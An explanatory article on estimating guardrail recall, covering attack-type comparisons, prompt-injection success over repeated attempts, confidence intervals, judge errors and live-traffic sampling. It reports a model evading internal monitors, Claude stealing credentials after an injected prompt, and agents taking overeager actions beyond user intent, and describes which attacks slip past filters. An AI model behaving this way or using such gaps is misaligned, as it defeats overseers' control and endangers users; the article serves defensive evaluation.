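The same disguise lowers the filter's recall by 8 to 38 points, depending on the threshold. So if one product loses 8 points and another loses 38, they may differ only in how often they flag harmless messages. A comparison of robustness has to hold the false-positive rate constant, which many published comparisons do not do.

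To restore 75% recall on disguised requests, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.33, which raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 9%. On a million mostly harmless messages, that means roughly 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Retraining the filter on the disguise could shift the harmful curve back to the right without the extra false alarms, until attackers find another disguise.

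Real disguises shift scores by different amounts. A comparison of attack types shows that some barely affect a filter, while others move nearly every item's score below the threshold.

### Recall by type of attack

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison by attack type in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), which tests guardrails against nine attack methods. For filters that read requests, the paper's "pass guardrail rate" is the miss rate, and the table converts it into recall for four of these filters. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, Llama Guard here is the original 2023 version, and Prompt Guard is a small Meta classifier that looks for signs of an attack.

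| Attack type | Choice of items | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | fixed | 97% | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Automated optimisation, unreadable text | tailored to the model | 98% | 100% | 61% | 92% |
| Automated optimisation, readable text | tailored to the model | 98% | 99% | 52% | 58% |
| Written by another AI model | adaptive | 94% | 93% | 54% | 6% |
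| Mutated human templates | adaptive | 100% | 98% | 32% | 100% |
| Implicit wording | tailored to the model | 50% | 64% | 16% | 6% |
| Translated into Bengali | fixed | 20% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| Prepared multi-turn attacks | fixed | 24% | 26% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Adaptive multi-turn attacks | adaptive | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

WildGuard's recall ranges from 100% to 2%, and both extremes come from adaptive attacks. It caught every attempt by the attack that mutates existing human-written jailbreak templates, and it may well have seen many similar templates in training. Adapting does little to help an attack if every version still looks like a familiar jailbreak. The Bengali requests, though a fixed set, got past WildGuard far more often than the mutated templates did.

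Prompt Guard has the most uneven results. It caught all the human-written jailbreaks and none of the Bengali requests, which are translations of harmful questions and contain few of the patterns it detects. A narrower filter in the study flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 38% of the unreadable attacks and nothing in the other eight groups.

The jailbreak collection has 1,000 prompts, the prepared set has 600 conversations and the Bengali set has 315 prompts. The other six methods each started from the same 100 harmful instructions, so a single instruction changes their recall figures by one percentage point. The false-positive rates also differ. When WildGuard read only the request, it flagged more than 10% of 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. Its recall on human-written jailbreaks was 97% at the same setting.

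Requests that a filter missed often did no damage. Llama 3 8B, the model behind the filters, gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of the Bengali requests with no guardrail, and the rate was the same with WildGuard, which missed 80% of them. Adaptive conversations got past WildGuard 98% of the time and drew a fully harmful answer 96% of the time. Fewer of these misses are harmless because the attacker works towards a harmful answer and discards attempts that get past the filter but fail against the model.

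The study's pass rates for filters that read the model's answers make recall look higher than it is. Wang and colleagues rank the answer-reading version of GuardReasoner best, with an average pass rate of 14.1%. For all three answer filters, however, the pass rate is identical to the attack success rate in every column. The denominator must therefore include attempts that the model refused, where there was no harmful answer to catch, so these pass rates can't be compared directly with those of input filters. For example, WildGuard passed 2.0% of the human-written jailbreaks when it read answers, which looks like a recall of 98%. But without a guardrail, the model gave harmful answers to only 7.8% of those jailbreaks. WildGuard's recall on harmful answers was therefore about 74%, assuming that the model would have given similar answers in both runs.

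All three answer filters also let through 95% or 96% of the adaptive conversation attacks, although they process both the user's messages and the replies. A method that examines the target model's internal calculations did best against these attacks, but 64% still succeeded.

These are older guardrails in front of a small model, so the exact percentages don't describe current products. The results still show that a filter can have recall near 100% on several well-known jailbreak types and close to zero on attacks that build up gradually over a conversation.

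### Tests of whole products

Some newer evaluations compare disguised and undisguised requests but measure how often the whole product refuses. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't score well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject.

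The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, which reduces disagreement about what a model should refuse. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attack techniques later, so a high score currently shows that a model resists common disguises but doesn't establish its worst-case performance. Isolating the effect of disguise would also require testing the same requests with and without it.

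Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own endpoints, which may include filters, and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This reasonably simulates what an attacker would do with each. But a gap between a proprietary model's score and an open model's score reflects both training and filtering, and neither score measures a guardrail's recall.

Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Between single prompts and multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from a few percent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models.

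Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models for multi-turn attacks, at about 8%. The ordering of the test conditions is therefore better treated as a tendency. A long conversation gives an attacker more chances to adapt, but it also gives a model or filter more evidence of the user's intent. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends publishing both rates and manually reviewing any model for which they differ by more than 15 points. More than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 points.

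The adaptive attacker can also be an AI model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a filter catches each attempt independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − rⁿ

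With 95% recall and 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 99% recall and 100 attempts, it is 63%. The results are close because the number of attempts in each case is one divided by the miss rate, which gives a chance of about 63% whenever the miss rate is small.

| Recall per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
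| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |

If someone makes 100 independent attempts, a filter needs a recall of about 99.95% to keep the chance that any of them gets through below 5%. That is the chance of getting past the filter, which is different from the chance of getting a harmful answer.

Repeated attempts matter even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's coding product has an automatic mode in which a classifier approves or stops an AI agent's actions. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the classifier misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent attempts five overeager actions during a long job, and the classifier judges them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 61%.

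Failed attempts set off alarms that the operator can act on. An attacker facing 99% recall sets off 99 alarms, on average, before the first success. If the operator closes an account at its third alarm, the attacker has only a 3% chance of getting through first. With a false-positive rate of 1%, however, an account that sends 500 harmless messages has an 88% chance of reaching three alarms, so the operator would close most of its busiest customers' accounts. The rule would work only with a much lower false-positive rate, or with a person reviewing the alarms before an account is closed. Attackers can also open new accounts. If the guardrail is freely downloadable, they can practise on their own copy, where the operator never sees the failures.

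### When attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that every attempt on every target has the same chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success per attempt on average, but 90% of the targets are impossible to breach and each attempt on the other 10% has a 50% chance of success. After 20 attempts on each target, the attacker will have breached almost all the weak targets and none of the others, or about 10% of the total. If all the targets had been equally hard to breach, the figure would have been 64%.

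This holds for any mixture of targets. If p is the chance of success on a given target and E stands for the average over targets, then

1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ

The left side is the true average chance of at least one breach, and the right side is the chance calculated from the mean rate. The two are equal only if all targets are equally difficult or n is 1. They otherwise differ because further attempts on a target that has already been breached don't increase the number of breached targets. Near-identical attempts have a similar effect, because a filter that caught one will probably catch the next.

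Learning from failed attempts, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker starts with a 1% chance and gains one percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 90%, compared with 18% if the chance per attempt stays at 1%.

Anthropic's published figures on prompt injection allow a partial test of which effect is stronger. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The figures are attack success rates for the model, sometimes with its safeguards, so one minus the rate isn't the recall of a separate filter, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

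On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures alone can't show whether differences between targets outweigh attackers' learning, because the single-attempt figure is rounded. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, 100 independent attempts would succeed 9.5% of the time, and the lower reported figure would suggest that differences between targets outweigh learning. But a true rate of 0.057% would also round to 0.1%, and it would give about 5.5% after 100 independent attempts.

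Prompt injections succeed more often when attackers can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15. VentureBeat reports rates of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

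| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. But every reported rate is below the prediction, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens sharply with more attempts. Attacks succeeded against about a third of the targets within ten attempts. They succeeded against only about 44% of the remaining targets in the next 90, whereas a constant 4.7% chance per attempt would have led to success against nearly all of them. This calculation assumes that the percentages all describe the same set of targets.

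The most likely explanation is that some combinations of task and attack are much easier than others. Attackers may also have learned between attempts, but not enough to cancel out the effect. The same arithmetic may not hold for a human attacker who has weeks to work on one target, and so has far more opportunity to learn than a program with 100 tries.

An easy target can also remain at high risk when the average attack success rate is low. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a malicious prompt that looked like ordinary work instructions. Claude stole credentials in 24 of 25 runs, a 96% success rate for this attack, while Anthropic's benchmark average is a fraction of a percent. Anthropic explains that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch because the instructions came from the user.

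Attack success also varies with the product around the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. With the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, while attacks in Gray Swan's more general test had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts.

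Some tests with many attempts report the share of attempts that succeed rather than the chance of at least one success. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If each environment received the same number of attacks, the share of environments with at least one breach could have been anything from 1.4%, with all the successes in a few environments, to 100%, with one or two in each. A reader who mistakes 1.4% for the chance of a breach after 100 attempts could underestimate that chance by a factor of 70.

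Many developers don't publish enough to check how disguise and repeated attempts affect their safeguards. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Opus 4.8. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A single score on a fixed set of known attacks isn't a reliable estimate of how often someone who keeps trying will succeed.

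### Ordinary and severe misuse

Most users aren't determined attackers, so for much ordinary misuse, performance against such an attacker is a poor way to judge a guardrail. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 abusive or otherwise mildly harmful requests a month, nearly all of them undisguised. Raising average recall from 95% to 97% stops 200 more of them, while making the filter robust against a rare and difficult disguise may stop none. An operator who wants to know how much everyday harm gets through should use average recall, with the input groups weighted to match real traffic.

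Average recall is a poor guide to misuse in which one success could do enormous damage. Few people attempt it, so they hardly affect the average, but those who do have strong reasons to keep trying. For these harms, the relevant figure is recall against the best attack a capable person could find.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures this kind of resistance by how much it costs to break. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques to build 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, which it ran against each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

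Finding such an attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. A test with random disguises would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do to these two models.

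The cost depends on the whole set of safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* includes refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors of the model's reasoning among these. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because the attacks were basic and already public. The $14,200 is the minimum its own search would have cost, and someone with a new idea might succeed for less.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's public tracker, launched later in 2026, also showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. High average recall on openly worded weapons requests is therefore weak evidence of safety in the domain where operators most want reassurance.

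Ordinary and severe misuse also overlap. Once a skilled attacker finds a working disguise, others can copy it without any skill, as with the shared templates that Piet and colleagues studied. A weakness that only an adaptive test would have found can turn up in ordinary traffic a month later, lowering average recall too. Attackers can also move to another product when one blocks them, so improving worst-case recall at a single company may do little to reduce severe misuse overall.

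## How certain a recall figure from a test set is

If a guardrail flags 285 of 300 harmful requests in a test, its measured recall is 95%. Another 300 requests of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure, such as 93% or 96%. A confidence interval is a range around the measured recall that allows for this chance variation. For 285 out of 300, the 95% interval runs from about 92% to 97%. It is called a 95% interval because, if many testers each drew a new sample and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true recall, which is the recall over the whole population of requests that the samples came from. That 95% is unrelated to the measured recall, which happens to be the same number in this example.

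### Counting the harmful items

The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the measured recall and n is the number of harmful items. For the example, it runs from 92.5% to 97.5%. The formula becomes unreliable as recall approaches 100%. If a filter catches 20 items out of 20, the term under the root is zero and the interval is just 100%, even though 20 items can't prove that a filter is perfect.

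The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true recall that would make the measured result unsurprising. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.95 and n = 300, the interval runs from 91.9% to 96.9%. The formula centres it roughly where the textbook interval would be with two more catches and two more misses. This adjustment matters a lot for 20 items but hardly at all for 3,000.

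In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared formulas for these intervals on 80,000 small simulated test sets with known true rates. With 100 items per set, textbook intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

The n in both formulas counts only harmful items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, 300 of them positive. The sample size for recall is 300, because the other 1,700 texts provide no information about misses. With only 30 positive texts and a measured recall of 88%, the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 96%.

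*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the automatic mode in Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 ordinary actions and the miss rate on 52 real "overeager" ones. The false-positive rate was 0.4%, with a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate was 17%, or about nine actions, and its interval is much wider, from 9% to 30%, because the set is so small. An action could enter that set only if Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session and someone captured and labelled it.

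The next table shows the Wilson interval around a measured recall of 95% for different numbers of harmful items.

| Caught | Harmful items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 76% to 99% |
| 57 | 60 | 86% to 98% |
| 285 | 300 | 92% to 97% |
| 2,850 | 3,000 | 94% to 96% |

Testing ten times as many items makes the interval only about three times narrower. In the base-rate example, 0.01% of messages are harmful, so a tester would need about three million random messages to collect 300 harmful ones. Most test sets therefore consist of items that someone wrote or selected on purpose.

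Recall figures also become much less certain when a tester splits 300 harmful items into input groups. Fifteen equal groups have 20 items each, so the first row of the table applies to each group. Latch measured 76% recall for Llama Guard 4 on 33 biology threats, with an interval from 59% to 87%. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish this result from gpt-oss-safeguard's 24%, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish two filters with 70% and 80% recall.

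Worst-group recall is the least certain figure. Suppose a filter has a true recall of 95% in each of 20 groups, and the tester tries 20 items per group. The chance that at least one group shows a recall of 85% or less is about 79%. It's worth testing the worst group again on new items before retraining the filter to improve its recall there.

Missing verdicts can make a recall figure less certain than its interval suggests. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that design genetic material, tried five general-purpose models as filters on stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 11 of 29, or 38%, with an interval from 21% to 55%. Those 29 are only the items on which it gave a verdict. Two of the other models judged 100 toxin items each. If Opus 4.8 received the same 100, it declined to answer or returned an error on 71 of them. Its recall would be 11%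 if all 71 counted as misses and 82% if they all counted as catches. Both figures fall outside the published interval.

### Ten variants of one request

The formulas assume that the items are independent, meaning that the result for one doesn't help predict the result for another. Tests of disguised requests usually violate this assumption, because testers rewrite the same few harmful requests in many ways.

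Suppose the 300 items are ten variants of each of 30 original requests. Statisticians call each set of variants a cluster. The within-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. At 0, two variants of one request are no more alike than two unrelated items, and at 1, the filter catches either all ten variants or none of them. With m variants per original, the number of independent items that would carry the same information is

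effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55. The measured recall is still 95%, but its Wilson interval widens from 92–97% to 86–98%.

Adding more variants of each original barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 variants of each original, the test has 3,000 items and an effective sample size of 59, and no number of variants can raise that above 60 at this correlation. Five new originals would increase it more than those 2,700 extra variants, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually spend it on new originals.

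The tester has to estimate the correlation from the data, which requires a record of which original each item came from. One method is to resample whole clusters with replacement, thousands of times, and see how much the recall varies. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) used this method in a test of how language models play strategic games, where repeated trials shared a prompt. Its four intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as intervals that treated the trials as independent. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the trials gave about as much information as one-seventeenth as many independent trials would have.

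These corrections also need a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clustering still gives intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. Anglin found that formula-based intervals are accurate only if the tester uses the effective sample size and increases the multiplier to allow for the small number of clusters.

### What zero misses prove

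A filter that catches every item in a test can still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A filter that catches 300 out of 300 independent items has therefore shown a recall of at least 99%, and a claim of 99.9% would need about 3,000 items without a miss.

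The same rule applies to false alarms. *BioFirewall* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged none of 63 harmless items, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.000. The interval comes from resampling the data, and resampling 63 zeros can only produce more zeros. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.8%, or 48,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a similar result better. For zero false positives in 10,000 samples, it gives a Wilson upper bound of 0.038%. (The rule of three gives a smaller figure, 0.03%, because it leaves 5% on one side, while the two-sided Wilson interval leaves 2.5% on each.) It also states that its template-built baseline can't establish whether the filter would catch kinds of harmful content it wasn't tuned for.

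### The test of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its coding customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten runs of each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

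If all 720 runs for a model are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always turn out alike, only the 72 scenarios count, and the bound is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the bound is about 2.3%. The test can't show which bound is right, because the correlation can't be estimated from 720 identical results. A bound of 4% is safer to quote, since the runs repeated the same attacks and differed mainly in the model's randomness. Using three models doesn't lower the bound, because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

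The result is also weak evidence about the filter, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves. Without auto mode or any other additional safeguard, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 for each of the three models). If two successes were expected and the runs were independent, a filter that did nothing would have had about a 14% chance of the same perfect score. The models may have resisted so well partly because the attackers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

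In the same test, OpenAI's filter had more attacks to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 successes) with full access and 5.83% of the time (42 successes) with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. The reviewer apparently stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Claude's perfect score doesn't allow a comparable estimate for auto mode.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he would like to believe the company had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He was still worried about malicious instructions in content that agents read (Willison, 2026). According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger later tested three variants of an attack on Claude Code in auto mode, running each five times, and reported success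 rates of 60% to 80%.

Rehberger's result is consistent with the 4% bound because a confidence interval covers only the population that the sample came from, which here means attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs wrote. His attack wasn't one of them, so more runs of those 72 scenarios would not have revealed it. For the same reason, the interval doesn't account for attacks that nobody has thought of yet or for contamination of the test set.

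Other tests of auto mode show the same thing with larger samples. The intervals in this table are Wilson intervals that treat every item as independent.

| Harmful items | Number | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 83% | 70% to 91% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 94.3% | 92.7% to 95.6% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 89% | 87% to 91% |

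The third row describes a later version of the classifier than the first two, so improvements may explain part of its difference from them. But the first two rows describe the same version, and their intervals don't overlap. Someone who had only the synthetic test would have been very confident that recall was above 92%, and would have been wrong about the real actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on real actions "the honest number".

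*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate significantly higher than 17%. One reason was that auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without sending them to the classifier. In a later adversarial test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, improvements to the classifier cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

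### Wrong labels

A recall figure also depends on the test set being labelled correctly. Suppose 1,000 items are labelled harmful, but 50 of them are actually harmless. A perfect filter flags only the other 950, so its measured recall is 95%. A worse filter that flags all 1,000 scores 100%, even though 50 of those flags are false alarms.

If e is the share of "harmful" items that are really harmless, r the true recall and f the share of the mislabelled items that the filter flags, then

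measured recall = (1 − e)r + e·f

If 5% of the items labelled harmful are mislabelled (e = 5%), a filter with a true recall of 97% that flags a tenth of the mislabelled items scores 92.7%, while one with a true recall of 94% that flags all of them scores 94.3%. Adding more test items narrows the interval around the measured recall but doesn't correct this error.

Labellers can also make the opposite error and mark a harmful item as harmless. The item then drops out of the recall calculation, and a filter that lets it through is scored as correct. If the labeller overlooks mostly subtle items, which the filter also tends to miss, measured recall comes out too high.

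### Models as judges

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so many tests use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels. Two of the judges, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, were designed as guardrails.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and put them to four open models, either directly or with one of several attack methods. They wanted to test how well the judges worked under three changes from the conditions in which developers usually validate them. In attack shift, an attack distorts the model's answers so they no longer look like ordinary harmful text. In model shift, the answers come from a model with a different style. In data shift, the subject changes, and subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than open violence.

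People rated each answer from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or higher as harmful. They labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. On 90 assignments they reviewed, agreement on harmful versus harmless was 95%.

On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, where guessing would score 50%, many judges did little better than guessing. When models answered direct requests, the HarmBench judge correctly labeled 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge named JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

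The title somewhat overstates the case. To save labour, the researchers sent people only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. This left out nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge would get right, and kept many harmless answers that StrongREJECT had misjudged. The other judges would surely be more accurate across all answers. The selection also means that the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

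Even so, the errors are large enough that they can reverse a ranking of attacks. Of the answers StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so it was wrong about 78% of them. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong categories, but its counts, and its remark that answers become rarer as harmfulness rises, fit this reading.) In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

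Taking the consensus of several judges didn't fix this, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time, well below its usual accuracy. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Measured recall is too high when the judge that labels the test set makes the same mistakes as the filter, for instance because both learned from the same data. Suppose 1,000 answers are truly harmful and the filter catches 800, a recall of 80%. The judge labels only 850 of the 1,000 as harmful, and only those enter the calculation. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the filter's, the filter caught about 680 of the 850, and the measured recall is still about 80%. But if the judge labels as harmful 790 of the 800 answers that the filter caught and only 60 of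 the 200 that it missed, the measured recall is 790 ÷ 850, or 93%. If the filter's own labels were used as the judge's, the measured recall would be 100%.

The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so a tester can't work out from its accuracy alone how much it inflates the filter's recall. To find out, people have to label a random sample of the answers that the filter and the judge both passed as harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers an option that takes less work, a subset of the 41 kinds of request that judges handle most consistently, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. That makes comparisons between attacks more reliable, but the subset is a poor basis for a recall figure because it leaves out the requests that are hardest for models to judge, and a guardrail is likely to miss many of those.

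## How recall is estimated on live traffic

Live traffic doesn't come with labels, as a test set does, so an operator can't simply count the misses. The operator can ask people to review what the guardrail flagged and work out its precision, the share of flags that are correct. Calculating recall also requires the number of harmful items that the guardrail didn't flag, which the operator doesn't know. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* calls an operator who investigates only items scoring above the threshold "blind to the number of missed detections".

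Suppose a product handles ten million messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guardrail flags 900 of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 10,900 in total. At a minute each, reviewers can read every flagged message in about 182 hours and find that roughly 8% were flagged correctly. They would find almost the same precision if the guardrail had caught 900 of 950 harmful messages, or 900 of 5,000, even though recall would be 95% in the first case and 18% in the second.

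The 100 misses are spread among almost 9.99 million unflagged messages. If reviewers read one million of those at random, they can expect to find about ten misses. The reading would take about 16,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for about eight people. The estimate would still be rough, because the 95% interval for a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18, so recall could be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

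Even rare labelling errors can make the estimate badly wrong. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless message in 10,000 as harmful, they will report about 110 misses instead of ten, and estimated recall will fall from 90% to 45%. A second reviewer can check every message that the first marked as harmful, which takes little work because there are so few. Reviewing the messages also intrudes on privacy, since nearly all of the million come from people who did nothing wrong.

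### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If a guardrail works reasonably well, most of the harmful messages it misses score only slightly below the threshold. Reviewers can therefore find more misses per hour by reading more of the messages that score just below it.

The operator first sorts the unflagged messages into bands by score and chooses a different share of each band to read. Reviewers then label a random sample from each band. To correct for the uneven sampling, the operator counts each miss as one divided by the probability that its message was sampled. If reviewers read one message in 30 from a band, each miss they find there counts as 30, because it represents about 29 other misses among the messages nobody read.

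In the next table, 90 of the 100 misses are in the highest band, and reviewers read 30,000 messages from each band.

| Score band | Unflagged messages | Misses | Share read | Misses found, on average | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 90 | 1 in 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 9 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Lowest | 9,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 300 | 0.003 | 300 |

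Reviewers will typically find about 30 misses in the top band and none in the others. The operator multiplies 30 by 3, estimates that the guardrail missed 90 messages, and calculates a recall of 91%, close to the true 90%. The estimate is about as precise as one from a million random messages, but reviewers read less than a tenth as much.

The saving depends on few misses having very low scores, and disguised requests can break that assumption. Suppose the lowest band also contains 300 harmful messages in a code that the guardrail doesn't recognise. True recall would then be 69%. Reviewers would find one of those messages on average, but there is a 37% chance that they find none and the operator still reports 91%. A random sample of a million messages would have contained about 30. By the rule of three, finding no misses among 30,000 messages is consistent with up to about 900 in the lowest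 band, enough to bring recall below 50%. An operator who worries about disguise should therefore read more of the low-scoring messages than would be efficient for ordinary misuse. If the operator skips the lowest band, reweighting cannot account for the misses there.

The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities of harm. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) argues that combining bands with weighted sampling reduces random error even if the scores are noisy and the bands poorly chosen. The operator can also adjust the shares during sampling. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) developed a method for problems where as few as one item per million may be positive. It updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive, so that reviewers spend more time where new labels would improve the estimate most.

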